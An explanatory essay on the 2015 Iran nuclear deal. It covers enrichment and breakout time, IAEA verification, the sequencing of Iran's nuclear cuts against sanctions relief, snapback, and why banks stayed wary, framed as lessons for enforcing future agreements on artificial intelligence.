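# Sanctions relief and snapback in the Iran nuclear deal, and what they teach about enforcing agreements on AI

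## What was traded in the Iran nuclear deal?

The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (JCPOA) is commonly known as the Iran nuclear deal. Iran concluded it in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and agreed to let inspectors check them. In return, the others lifted many of the sanctions, or economic penalties, they had imposed on Iran over the programme.

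The full exchange lasted little more than two years. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and in September Britain, France and Germany (the E3) brought back United Nations sanctions. Israel and the United States began a wider campaign of air strikes in February 2026. The US Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) treats the deal as effectively no longer in force. Governments negotiating limits on dangerous work on artificial intelligence would have to settle many of the same questions, including who gives something up first and what happens after a breach.

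### Uranium, breakout time and inspectors

Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238. Nearly all the rest is uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of the element with a different atomic weight) that can sustain the chain reaction in a reactor or a bomb. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Iran does this with gas centrifuges, machines that spin a uranium gas at high speed to separate the heavier atoms from the lighter ones. Power reactors typically run on uranium with less than 5 percent uranium-235, some research reactors use 20 percent, and weapons use about 90 percent. The same machines can produce all of these grades, so a programme for reactor fuel can worry other states.

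Reactor fuel is also closer to bomb material than the enrichment percentages suggest. About 140 kilograms of natural uranium contain one kilogram of uranium-235. At 5 percent enrichment, that kilogram is in 20 kilograms of uranium, at 20 percent in 5 kilograms, and at 90 percent in 1.1 kilograms. Ignoring losses, the centrifuges have removed about 120 of the 139 kilograms of other isotopes by the time the uranium reaches 5 percent, a level used in power stations. A stockpile of low-enriched uranium therefore represents most of the work of making weapons material, so the negotiators had to limit the stockpile as well as the number of centrifuges.

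The limits in the deal were meant to keep Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, at a year or more for at least ten years. Breakout time depends on a state's enrichment capacity and on the size and enrichment level of its stockpile. In March 2022, long after Iran had passed the deal's limits, a US official put its breakout time at as little as one week. A year gives other governments time to detect an attempt, argue about it and apply economic pressure, which they could hardly do in a week.

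The Congressional Research Service describes gaps in breakout time as a measure. It assumes that Iran would use its declared facilities, although the US government had judged that Iran was more likely to use secret ones. It also leaves out the work of building the explosive device. US intelligence agencies thought in 2015 that this would take Iran a year, but that Iran could do it while the centrifuges were running. Negotiators used breakout time as a yardstick they could discuss in public, not as a full estimate of how soon Iran could have a bomb.

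The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was responsible for checking that Iran kept its nuclear commitments under the deal. Its authority in Iran comes mainly from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Every member of the treaty except the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France promises not to acquire nuclear weapons, and must accept a comprehensive safeguards agreement under which the IAEA checks all its nuclear material. The IAEA likens the basic task to auditing a bank. Inspectors compare a facility's books with what the state has reported, then check that the material is there. They also compare buildings with the designs the state submitted, and swipe surfaces for dust that could reveal undeclared work. An optional agreement, called an Additional Protocol, gives them more means to look for activities that a state has hidden. Iran signed one in late 2003 and stopped applying it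 in early 2006. The 2015 deal brought it back provisionally and added monitoring that applied only to Iran.

### The sanctions Iran wanted to escape

In 2002 the world learned of nuclear facilities that Iran had not disclosed. The IAEA's governing board later found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the UN Security Council, a fifteen-member body where five nuclear-weapon states hold permanent seats and a veto. In July 2006 the Council demanded that Iran suspend enrichment. Iran refused, and in December the Council voted unanimously for Resolution 1737, which restricted nuclear trade with Iran and froze the assets of people and firms linked to the programme. The Council offered to lift the measures if Iran suspended the suspect work, according to the United Nations' announcement, *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment*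 (2006).

Iran kept enriching, and the Council added three more rounds of sanctions. Resolution 1747 (2007) brought the first arms restrictions, and Resolution 1803 (2008) widened the measures. The United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Additional Sanctions on Iran* (2010) describes how Resolution 1929 (2010) expanded the arms embargo and tightened the rules on finance and shipping. All five permanent members, including Russia and China, voted for it, while Brazil and Turkey voted against and Lebanon abstained. The Council acted under Article 41 of the UN Charter, which allows it to order measures short of force, so the sanctions were binding on every member state. However, it had no means of its own to make states apply them.

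Much of the economic pressure came from elsewhere. By the time of the deal, Iran faced four kinds of sanctions. They bound different people, and different authorities could lift them.

| Kind | Who had to comply | Example | Who could lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN | All member states | Embargo on arms sales to Iran | The Security Council, unless a permanent member vetoed |
| EU | People and firms under EU law | Ban on importing Iranian oil | EU governments together |
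| US primary | Mainly US people and firms | Ban on nearly all US trade with Iran | The president in part, within limits set by Congress |
| US secondary | Foreign firms, on pain of US penalties | Penalties for buying Iranian oil | The president in part, within limits set by Congress |

The United States has no general power to tell a bank in Korea or Italy whom to lend to, but secondary sanctions let it freeze that bank's assets in the United States or cut it off from American banks. Few large banks can do without dollars, so most give up Iran when they have to choose between the two markets. Congress first ordered such penalties in 1996, against foreign firms that helped to develop Iran's oil, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Sanctions on Iran* (2026), and from 2010 it extended US sanctions to oil exports and other parts of the economy. The sanctions also kept Iran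 from using more than $120 billion of its reserves in foreign banks. The main economic benefit Iran could gain from any negotiation was therefore relief that Washington controlled, even though seven other parties took part.

### A trial with small stakes

The parties began with a modest interim deal, the Joint Plan of Action, which they agreed in Geneva on 24 November 2013. It ran for six months, and the parties could renew it by mutual consent. Under its terms (Arms Control Association, *Text of the Joint Plan of Action*), Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 percent. It diluted part of its 20 percent uranium and converted the rest into a form suited to reactor fuel. It also froze progress at its two enrichment plants, Natanz and Fordow, and at its unfinished reactor at Arak, and gave inspectors daily access to the enrichment plants.

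The sanctions relief was just as limited. The United States and the EU suspended sanctions on petrochemicals, gold and precious metals, and the United States suspended those on Iran's car industry. They stopped pushing Iran's remaining oil customers to buy less, and let Iran bring home an agreed amount of its oil money. The other sanctions stayed in force, with a promise that the UN, the EU and the US administration would impose no new nuclear-related ones. Iran kept its centrifuges. Either side could have let the arrangement lapse after six months without losing much.

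The interim deal served as a trial that gave each side a record of the other's compliance, since inspectors could confirm that Iran had done what it promised and Iran could see whether the money arrived. The parties had hoped to begin carrying out a final agreement within a year, but they took twenty months to reach one and extended the interim deal while they talked. It is less clear how much the trial proved, because it covered small, short-term promises made by the same leaders who had to keep them, whereas the final deal required large promises that would outlast those leaders' time in office.

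### A political commitment with a binding resolution behind it

The 2015 deal expanded the same exchange. Iran would cut its enrichment capacity and stockpile for ten to fifteen years. Once the IAEA confirmed Iran's first steps, the UN and EU would end most of their nuclear-related sanctions, and the United States would stop applying its own. US sanctions over terrorism, human rights and missiles stayed in place.

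The governments did not write the deal as a treaty. The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* lists what each side will do as "voluntary measures" and says they set no precedent for any other state. It has no clause on withdrawal. A US treaty needs the Senate's consent, which President Obama did not seek. A 2015 law gave Congress time to review any nuclear agreement with Iran before the president could ease statutory sanctions, but review is a much weaker form of approval than ratification. President Trump later ended US participation by presidential memorandum (Congressional Research Service, *Iran*, 2026). Ratification would have made leaving politically harder but not impossible. The United States withdrew in 2002 from the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences, using that treaty's withdrawal clause.

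The deal was a political bargain among eight parties, and legal force came from a separate document. Six days after the deal, the UN Security Council endorsed it in *Resolution 2231* (2015) and attached the text as an annex. The Council adopted this resolution under Article 41 too, and parts of it bound every UN member. For example, no state could sell Iran certain nuclear-related goods without approval through a special UN channel. The negotiators kept the two documents apart, with a footnote in the deal stating that the resolution's provisions are not provisions of the deal. The resolution did not make every promise in the deal legally binding. The American promise to keep sanctions lifted, which mattered most to Iran, remained largely a political commitment.

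### The commitment problem on both sides

Iran and its counterparts each had reason to doubt that the other would keep its word once it had what it wanted. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a promise is hard to believe because whoever makes it may later gain by breaking it. Chayes and Chayes (1993), legal scholars who were generally optimistic about treaties, accepted in *On Compliance* that a state's incentives can change between signing a treaty and having to comply with it.

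Iran feared that the United States would withdraw sanctions relief. Iran had to act first, by dismantling equipment and giving up most of its enriched uranium, and would need time to rebuild, whereas a US president could restore sanctions by signing an order. The United States undertook to make "best efforts in good faith" to sustain the deal, and the administration promised, "consistent with the respective roles of the President and the Congress", not to reimpose the sanctions. That wording left room for a later president or a hostile Congress to restore them. Iran warned in the same paragraph of the deal that it would treat any return of the sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its own commitments "in whole or in part".

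The other governments feared that Iran would cheat once it received sanctions relief. Iran would regain frozen money and oil customers early, its scientists would keep their knowledge, and punishing a later breach would require a new decision. The United States and the Europeans saw the Security Council as the obvious weak point. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, explains in Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back* (2025) that any permanent member could normally have vetoed new sanctions. The deal therefore included snapback, a procedure that let one state restore the old UN sanctions without facing a veto.

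### Help or penalties

Scholars disagree about why states keep agreements of this kind. Chayes and Chayes, who represent the managerial theory, hold that states seldom break treaties deliberately. More often the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the money or administration to do what it promised, or the change takes longer than expected. They recommend responding to breaches by clarifying the rules, sharing information, giving technical help and talking. They consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. If breaches persist, they suggest, the original bargain probably failed to reflect the interests of those bound by it.

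The enforcement theory comes from *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996). They accept that states usually comply with agreements, but think this is because states mostly sign agreements that require little change. They call an agreement deep if it makes states act very differently than they would have without it, and argue that deeper agreements need heavier penalties. In their model of two countries that start with 100 percent tariffs, a promise to cut tariffs by 5 percent holds if a country that cheats faces two periods of punishment. Even with permanent punishment, no promise to cut tariffs by more than about 37 percent would hold.

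By that definition the Iran deal was deep, since Iran had been expanding its programme and agreed to shrink it. The negotiators drew on both theories. They set up a Joint Commission of all the participants to discuss complaints before anyone resorted to punishment, and they offered Iran technical cooperation on civilian nuclear power. They also kept the threat that UN sanctions would return. The penalties were uneven. If Iran broke the deal, it faced the return of sanctions that bound every UN member, but if the United States broke it, Iran's main recourse was to exceed its own nuclear limits. That would give the remaining participants grounds to bring the UN sanctions back.

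## What did Iran have to do before sanctions were lifted?

The other governments lifted no further sanctions until Iran had made its first nuclear cuts and the IAEA had confirmed them, which took six months from July 2015. The deal's *Annex V*, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (the EEAS), schedules the exchange around five dates.

| Date | What fixed the date | What Iran owed | What the others owed |
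|---|---|---|---|
| Finalisation Day, 14 July 2015 | End of the talks | Start work on inspection arrangements with the IAEA | Send a draft resolution to the Security Council |
| Adoption Day, 18 October 2015 | 90 days after the Council endorsed the deal | Tell the IAEA that it would apply the Additional Protocol; answer questions about past weapons work | Prepare US waivers and EU law to take effect on Implementation Day |
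| Implementation Day, 16 January 2016 | IAEA confirmation of Iran's first steps | Finish the cuts and admit the new monitoring | Lift the main nuclear-related sanctions |
| Transition Day, 18 October 2023 | Eight years after Adoption Day, or sooner if the IAEA concluded that all Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use | Seek ratification of the Additional Protocol | EU: end further sanctions. US: seek repeal of the sanctions laws |
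| Termination Day, 18 October 2025 | Ten years after Adoption Day, unless UN sanctions had returned | No new step | Let Resolution 2231 expire; EU: end its last nuclear-related sanctions |

The 90 days before Adoption Day gave the US Congress and Iran's parliament time to review the deal. Implementation Day had no fixed date and would come once the IAEA had verified Iran's work. This gave Iran a reason to work quickly, and it finished 90 days after Adoption Day. The commitments for Transition Day were weaker, since each government promised only to ask its legislature to act. The United States had left the deal by Transition Day, and the E3 restored the UN sanctions a few weeks before Termination Day, so the later exchanges never took place in full.

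### Centrifuges, uranium and the Arak reactor

Iran began by removing centrifuges. Inspectors had counted a total of 19,138 at the main Natanz plant and Fordow, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2015). Within four weeks of Adoption Day, Iran had taken more than 4,000 out of Natanz. The IAEA confirmed in its certification report, *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016), that 6,104 were left at the two plants by 16 January 2016.

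| | Before the cuts | On 16 January 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Main Natanz plant | 15,420 IR-1 centrifuges (the oldest model) and 1,008 of the newer IR-2m | 5,060 IR-1 |
| Fordow | 2,710 IR-1, some of them enriching | 1,044 IR-1, with no uranium on the site |
| Low-enriched uranium gas | 8,306 kg at up to 5 percent | At most 300 kg at up to 3.67 percent, including the equivalent in other chemical forms |
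| Arak reactor | Core vessel in place | Core vessel out and full of concrete |
| Heavy water | No regular monitoring | At most 130 tonnes, under IAEA monitoring |
| Inspection | Safeguards agreement, plus extra access under the interim deal | Additional Protocol, plus monitoring from uranium mills to centrifuge workshops |

Most of the uranium left by sea on 28 December 2015, when a ship sailed for Russia with more than 25,000 pounds (about 11 tonnes) of low-enriched material, according to *Secretary of State Kerry's Update on Progress Toward Implementation Day of JCPOA* (2015). The cargo included all of Iran's 20 percent enriched uranium that was not already in fuel plates for a research reactor. Russia sent natural uranium in exchange, Kazakhstan supplied part of it, and Norway helped to pay. Russia later gave a detailed breakdown of the cargo to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members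 coordinate their nuclear exports, but the breakdown was never made public, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Update on Iran's Stocks of 3.5 Percent LEU* (2016).

Fordow troubled other governments because Iran had been building it in secret until Western intelligence exposed it in 2009. Iran removed the centrifuges and pipework from one of the site's two wings and kept six cascades in the other. It adapted two of these to make stable isotopes, which are not radioactive, left two idle and kept two spinning without uranium. The deal barred enrichment at Fordow for fifteen years.

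The unfinished reactor at Arak offered a different route to a bomb. A reactor that burns natural uranium and uses heavy water (water made with a heavier form of hydrogen) produces plutonium, which can replace highly enriched uranium in a weapon. The Arms Control Association's *The Nonproliferation Impact of Iran Nuclear Deal Implementation Day* (2016) puts the original design's potential output at nearly 8 kilograms a year, enough for two weapons, and the new design's at less than 1 kilogram. Iran removed the calandria, the vessel at the centre of the core, and filled its openings with concrete. The deal also capped Iran's stock of heavy water. On 17 February 2016 the IAEA measured 130.9 tonnes, just over the limit, and a week later Iran had shipped 20 tonnes abroad.

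### What the inspectors certified

The IAEA relied mostly on counting, sealing and watching. Iran moved the surplus Natanz centrifuges to a second hall of the same plant, where the agency monitored them continuously. Inspectors numbered the rotor tubes and bellows, the parts that limit how fast a state can build new centrifuges. Iran welded the pipes on the research lines so that the enriched and depleted streams mixed again and nobody could draw off the enriched uranium. It also removed the rotors from one older cascade and injected epoxy resin into the pipework.

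Iran also had to accept closer monitoring by the agency. It allowed instruments that measure enrichment levels as the plant runs and electronic seals that report their own status. It gave inspectors long-term visas and daily access to the Natanz enrichment buildings on request. It agreed to declare any new nuclear facility as soon as it decided to build one, under a rule called modified Code 3.1.

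On 16 January 2016 the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, confirmed that Iran had taken each of the steps listed in Annex V. He did not declare the whole programme peaceful. Two months earlier the agency had written that it could not give "credible assurance about the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities". It needed the Additional Protocol to investigate that, and the deal gave it until Transition Day to do so. Inspectors could check the Annex V steps in a few months because they can count the centrifuges in a hall they know about.

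The report also started the relief. The UN Security Council had decided in Resolution 2231 that its seven earlier resolutions on Iran would end when it received the IAEA's confirmation, so it did not need to vote again. The EU regulation and the American waivers were ready. On the same day, US Secretary of State John Kerry declared the American commitments in effect in the two-sentence *Statement by Secretary Kerry* (2016), and President Obama revoked four executive orders. No government had to make a further political decision that could have stalled the exchange, although any of them could have refused relief if Iran had not met the conditions.

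The International Atomic Energy Agency monitored Iran's compliance with the deal but was not a party to it. It estimated that the extra work in Iran would cost €9.2 million a year, and for 2016 all of that had to come from voluntary contributions.

*JCPOA Exemptions Revealed* (Albright and Stricker, 2016) accepted that Iran had met most of the conditions, but reported that the Joint Commission had secretly exempted some items before Implementation Day. These included low-enriched uranium in solid and liquid waste and some large hot cells, the shielded rooms used to handle radioactive material. Without the exemptions, according to the paper, Iran would have missed the limits. The IAEA published the documents in December 2016, according to The Weekly Standard's *U.N. Agency Publishes Secret Iran Deal Docs On Exemptions Obama Admin Dismissed*. Uranium in waste is a poor starting point for a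 bomb, so the exemptions probably did little to shorten breakout time. The secrecy did more damage, because outsiders had judged the certification against the original text without knowing that the participants had adjusted it.

### How much longer would a bomb take?

In *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon*, the White House put Iran's breakout time at two to three months before the deal and twelve months or more after the first steps. Kerry said the shipment to Russia alone had more than tripled the earlier time.

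The White House's two-to-three-month estimate looks reasonable for a state using all its equipment. The estimate dates from before the 2013 interim deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program*. Iran then held about 200 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20 percent, a level that takes about 90 percent of the work of reaching weapons grade. Iran had diluted or converted that gas by 2015, but Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Potential before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* still gives an estimate of under two months for late 2015, assuming Iran would feed in its low-enriched uranium. According to the same analysis, it could have taken longer if Iran ran fewer machines.

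Detecting an open violation would have taken little of that year. According to an estimate from the Washington Institute, a think tank, inspectors would have noticed one within about two weeks, and the IAEA's board would have needed another week or two to act.

In January 2019, US intelligence agencies still estimated that Iran would need about a year to produce enough fissile material for a bomb. The deal was never meant to keep that time at a year permanently, since it let Iran add advanced centrifuges in its later years. *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016), from the Institute for Science and International Security, estimates that the time would fall to four months by year thirteen, based on an enrichment plan that the parties had kept confidential.

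### The inquiry into past weapons work

Iran also had to answer questions about its past nuclear work. The IAEA had collected evidence that Iran once worked on designing a nuclear weapon, which Iran denied. On the day the deal was concluded, the agency and Iran signed a separate "road-map" for settling the matter by the end of the year. Iran sent written explanations in August, the IAEA replied with questions in September, and experts met until mid-October.

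Amano published the findings on 2 December in the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015). The agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive device before the end of 2003, and that some activities continued afterwards. It found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring certain skills, and it had no credible signs of such activity after 2009. It could not determine what had happened at Parchin, a military site where it suspected explosives tests. Iran said that one building there had stored chemicals, but the samples did not support this. Since the agency first asked for access in 2012, Iran had rebuilt parts of the building and scraped the ground around it, which "seriously undermined" verification. On 15 December the IAEA's board ended its consideration of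 the issue.

Critics thought that this let Iran off too lightly. In his testimony to the US Senate, *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, Albright (2015) had urged Congress to withhold relief until the IAEA's concerns were met. He argued that inspectors who did not know who had done the work, and where, could hardly establish that it had stopped, and that Iran and others would learn that stonewalling works. After the assessment came out, the Wisconsin Project's *Questions Remain in "Final" Report on Iran's Alleged Weapons Work* made the narrower complaint that, on most of the twelve issues, the IAEA had repeated its 2011 evidence because Iran had told it little new.

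The Obama administration had told Congress that an Iranian admission was "not necessary for purposes of verifying commitments going forward". The White House argued that the United States had already made its judgement about the past and that strong monitoring would catch any resumption. Amano defended the assessment as "factual, technically sound and balanced". The deal also banned weapons-related work such as computer models of nuclear explosions, so Iran could no longer justify such work as civilian or conventional military activity, as it had before.

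The critics were right that the road-map required Iran to complete a series of exchanges on time, which it could do with evasive answers. But insisting on a confession would have jeopardized the removal of several tonnes of enriched uranium, which mattered more to breakout time than an account of work done before 2003. Accepting evasive answers did leave later inspectors with less to go on when they looked for hidden activity.

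### Why the order mattered

The deal was front-loaded, meaning that Iran had to do much of its part at the start, and Iran's leaders tried to limit the risk. In October 2015 the Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, approved the deal with conditions in a letter reproduced in The Iran Primer's *Khamenei Approves Nuclear Deal*. He said Iran was not to rebuild the Arak reactor or exchange its enriched uranium until the IAEA had closed the file on past weapons work. He also wanted firm agreements on the replacement reactor and the uranium swap.

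Iran started removing centrifuges in October 2015, but it shipped out most of its enriched uranium only after the IAEA's board had closed its inquiry into possible past weapons work. It removed the core vessel of its Arak reactor in January 2016. Iran therefore began with the steps it could most easily reverse. After the uranium left, Iran waited only nineteen days for sanctions to be lifted.

The uranium would have been slow to replace. Albright expected the 5,060 permitted centrifuges to make about 100 kilograms of low-enriched gas a month, so rebuilding the stockpile would have taken Iran more than six years. The Arak vessel was unusable. But Iran destroyed very few of its centrifuges and put some 13,000 into storage. *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), from the Philadelphia think tank FPRI, had warned before the deal that Iran could quickly reverse such a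 step. It cited analysts who could find no way of disabling centrifuges that would take Iran more than six months to undo, and noted that North Korea had undone similar measures faster than expected. Seals and cameras would reveal that Iran was taking the machines back, but they could not stop it.

Storing the old centrifuges had some advantages for the other side. Iran had to draw on them for spare parts and replacements, and could not build new IR-1s until the stock ran low. Storage also made the deal easier for Iran to accept, since Iran could use the machines to recover its position if sanctions came back. After Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019, its breakout time fell to three or four months by December 2020, according to an Arms Control Association (2021) fact sheet.

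## What sanctions relief did Iran get, and how secure was it?

From 16 January 2016, Iran could again sell as much oil as it could pump, and foreign firms could deal with most of its economy without risking US penalties. Governments lifted the sanctions through several legal instruments, some much easier to undo than others. Relief from US secondary sanctions on Iran's oil and banks depended on waivers that expired every few months unless the US administration renewed them.

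### How each kind of relief could end

| Sanctions | What the governments did in January 2016 | How the sanctions could return |
|---|---|---|
| UN resolutions | The Security Council's seven resolutions ended; narrower limits on arms, missiles and nuclear trade replaced them | One state could start snapback |
| EU measures | The EU ended its economic and financial sanctions and kept those on arms and missile technology | EU governments would have to agree on new measures |
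| US executive orders | President Obama revoked four orders and part of a fifth | A president could sign a new order |
| US sanctions lists | The Treasury removed hundreds of Iranian banks, companies and people | The Treasury could list them again |
| US statutes | The State Department waived them for 120 or 180 days at a time | The administration could let a waiver lapse |

The UN resolutions had formally ended and the American statutes were still law, but in both cases sanctions could return if governments failed to act. After a complaint, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The American waivers needed renewing even if nobody had complained. EU relief was more secure because it lasted until the member governments jointly decided otherwise. In the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, the EU also promised not to restore its sanctions outside the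 dispute procedure. The American promise was qualified by a reservation about the roles of the president and Congress, but the EU's was not.

The Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions* (2018) lists the waivers law by law. The shortest, at 120 days, covered a 2012 law that threatened foreign banks if their countries did not cut their purchases of Iranian oil. Three other laws, on energy investment, shipping, insurance and trade in metals, needed waivers about every six months. The Obama administration renewed all the waivers on 18 January 2017, two days before it left office. The Trump administration kept renewing them, but on 12 January 2018 Trump said he would not do so again unless Congress and US allies fixed what he saw as the deal's weaknesses. He left the deal on 8 May, four days before the 120-day waiver was due to expire.

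Only Congress could repeal the statutes, and the administration had promised to ask it to do so by October 2023. In December 2016 Congress instead extended one of the waived laws, the Iran Sanctions Act, for ten years. The extension left the waiver in place but kept the penalties available to any later president.

Waivers helped the US government because the president could grant them without a vote in Congress that he would probably have lost, and could bring back the penalties without asking anyone if Iran cheated. The disadvantages were mainly for Iran, which had to persuade investors to rely on temporary relief.

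### The embargo and the dollar

The deal's *Annex II*, which sets out the sanctions commitments, confines most of the American relief to "non-U.S. persons". Nearly all American companies and citizens were still barred from doing business with Iran. As exceptions, the United States promised to license sales of passenger aircraft, let foreign subsidiaries of American companies trade with Iran, and allow imports of Iranian carpets and food, including pistachios and caviar.

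The embargo also restricted foreigners' dollar payments. When a company in one country pays a company in another in dollars, their banks usually settle the payment through accounts at a bank in the United States, a step called clearing. Until November 2008, American banks could clear payments for Iran that began and ended with foreign banks. The deal did not restore that permission. American banks and their foreign branches could not clear transactions involving Iran, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury and U.S. Department of State's *Guidance Relating to the Lifting of Certain U.S. Sanctions* (2016).

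This was awkward for Iran because traders usually price oil in dollars. Customers could pay in other currencies, but *Islamic Republic of Iran Selected Issues* (Basdevant, Cakir and colleagues, 2017), a study by International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff, found that Iran had trouble exchanging large sums from India, South Korea and Oman without going through dollars. In January 2016 the US government agreed to pay Iran $1.7 billion to settle an old dispute over weapons that Iran had paid for before the 1979 revolution. It had to send the money in foreign currency through the Dutch and Swiss central banks, because its own regulations barred direct dollar transfers to Iranian banks.

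Foreign firms also had to avoid everyone still on the Treasury's sanctions list, which included the Revolutionary Guard (a branch of Iran's armed forces) and its affiliates. A foreign bank that knowingly handled a significant payment for one of them could still lose its accounts at American banks. As of June 2016, thirty-two American states also had their own sanctions, most of which barred investing pension funds in companies that did business with Iran or giving those companies government contracts. The federal government had promised to encourage state officials to take account of its change in policy.

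### Oil came back quickly

The IMF's *Islamic Republic of Iran 2018 Article IV Consultation* (2018) gives the best overall picture of the economic results. Iran's financial year ends on 20 March, so 2016/17 covers most of the first fourteen months of relief. The 2017/18 figures are estimates the IMF made shortly before the year ended.

| | 2015/16 | 2016/17 | 2017/18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude oil exports, million barrels a day | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
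| Oil and gas export revenue | $26.9 billion | $49.8 billion | $63.7 billion |
| Growth of the whole economy | -1.6% | 12.5% | 4.3% |
| Growth of the oil sector | 7.2% | 61.6% | 5.2% |
| Growth outside oil | -3.1% | 3.3% | 4.0% |

Oil exports returned to about their 2011 level within two years. European refiners, who had bought about 600,000 barrels a day before the EU embargo, resumed buying in March 2016. The growth figure of 12.5 percent replaced an IMF estimate of 6.6 percent made a year earlier, so accounts from 2017 describe a smaller boom. By either figure, most of the growth came from oil. Unemployment was higher in 2017/18 than in 2015/16, and the IMF found that incomes were no higher than ten years earlier.

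Estimates of the frozen money differ because they measure different things. Iran had about $115 billion of reserves in foreign banks when sanctions ended, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Iranian officials said in February 2016 that they had gained access to it. But about $60 billion of that was already committed, either to creditors such as China or to cover bad loans to Iranian energy companies. The IMF's *Islamic Republic of Iran 2016 Article IV Consultation* (2017) put the blocked assets and oil receipts released at about $30 billion. Iran therefore received much less spendable cash than the $115 billion total implied, though $30 billion was still more than it had earned from oil and gas exports in the year before relief.

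Aircraft were the most visible purchases. Iran Air, the state airline, ordered 80 aircraft from Boeing and 100 from Airbus in December 2016. The deliveries would take years and required American licences, even for Airbus, because its aircraft contain American parts. When the United States left the deal, Airbus had delivered three aircraft and Boeing none.

### Banks that turned down lawful business

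Sanctions specialists call it overcompliance when a bank or company refuses lawful business because it fears a later penalty or finds it too costly to prove that the business is lawful. European banks had reason to fear penalties. Since 2010 the US Department of Justice had fined non-American banks about $15 billion over sanctions, money laundering and terrorist financing, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Banks cannot invest in Iran without US guarantees*. In 2014 BNP Paribas alone had to pay $8.9 billion over dealings with Iran, Cuba and Sudan. The banks wanted a firm guarantee that the department would not prosecute them for returning to Iran, but Kerry did not obtain one.

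In May 2016 Kerry met executives from Deutsche Bank, HSBC, BNP Paribas, Barclays and several other banks in London to reassure them that "legitimate business" with Iran was open to them (*European Bank Chiefs Assured by Kerry Iran Business Is Possible*, BloombergQuint, 2016). After the meeting, Standard Chartered and Société Générale said they had no plans to resume business with Iran (*Kerry: Euro Banks Free to Deal with Iran*, The Iran Primer). Stuart Levey of HSBC, who had earlier run American sanctions policy at the Treasury, objected in the Wall Street Journal that Washington was urging foreign banks to do what it still forbade American banks to do. Meanwhile, the Treasury was warning banks about the rules that remained, according to a Council on Foreign Relations commentary.

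Some banks would not even discuss Iran. A reporter from the magazine Euromoney arrived for an interview on the subject with one bank and learned that its compliance department had just vetoed it. Industrial firms such as Daimler and Peugeot did look for business in Iran, but they needed banks to move their money and finance large projects.

Small and medium-sized foreign banks did return. Iran's central bank counted 633 correspondent relationships (in which a foreign bank handles payments for an Iranian one) in 2006, about 50 in 2014, and 238 by the end of 2016. In a separate database that Basdevant and colleagues consulted, 125 of the relationships used euros and 7 used dollars. SWIFT, the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions, reconnected Iran's central bank and fifteen other Iranian banks in February 2016. Ordinary trade became cheaper and quicker to pay for, but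 Iran still lacked banks large enough to finance a refinery or a fleet of aircraft.

A bank that turned away a customer because it could not identify the owner was applying the law with ordinary care, not overcomplying. Basdevant and colleagues point out that many Iranian companies had complicated ownership, so a bank could not easily tell whether a customer belonged to someone on the sanctions list. Iran was also on the blacklist of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. In June 2016 the group suspended its call for countermeasures for a year, but kept Iran on the list. The customer was refused either way, and outsiders could not easily tell whether a bank was overcomplying or taking ordinary care.

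### Did the United States deliver what it had promised?

Iran complained that it was not getting the relief it was owed for limiting its nuclear program. In March 2016 a deputy governor of its central bank blamed "Iranophobia" in European banking, according to Rudaw's *Despite lifting of sanctions European banks wary of business with Iran*. A month later the foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, said that the United States "needs to do way more" to convince banks that business with Iran would not cost them. Iranian officials relied on paragraph 24 of the deal, which they read as requiring the United States to remove any restriction that kept Iran from getting the full benefit of relief.

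The United States replied that it had lifted every sanction it had promised to lift. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran Financial Sanctions Issues* notes that Washington had not explicitly committed to giving Iran access to dollars. The deal's wording supports the United States on this point. Paragraph 24 covers only "nuclear-related" sanctions, and it requires the participant concerned to consult Iran and to act if both agree that lifting the measure is appropriate. If they disagree, either can take the matter to the Joint Commission. *Annex II* excluded American banks from the relief, and Iran had accepted that text.

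Iran had a better case under other paragraphs. The American "best efforts" promise in paragraph 26 also covered preventing interference with Iran's "full benefit" from the lifting of sanctions, and in paragraph 33 all the participants promised to agree on steps to ensure Iran's access to finance and trade. In early 2016 Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew suggested that the administration might license foreign clearing houses to supply dollars for business with Iran, but it never did. In October 2016 the Treasury clarified that foreign banks could pay Iran from dollars they already held, but large European banks remained reluctant.

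The deal did little to stop American politics from scaring off investors. Paragraph 29 barred only policies "specifically intended to directly and adversely affect" normal trade with Iran, so the United States could add sanctions over missiles even if they also deterred banks. In February 2017, after an Iranian missile test, it sanctioned another 13 people and 12 companies. Under paragraph 28, senior officials were to support the deal publicly, but a footnote limited this on the American side to members of the administration, so Congress was free to threaten new sanctions.

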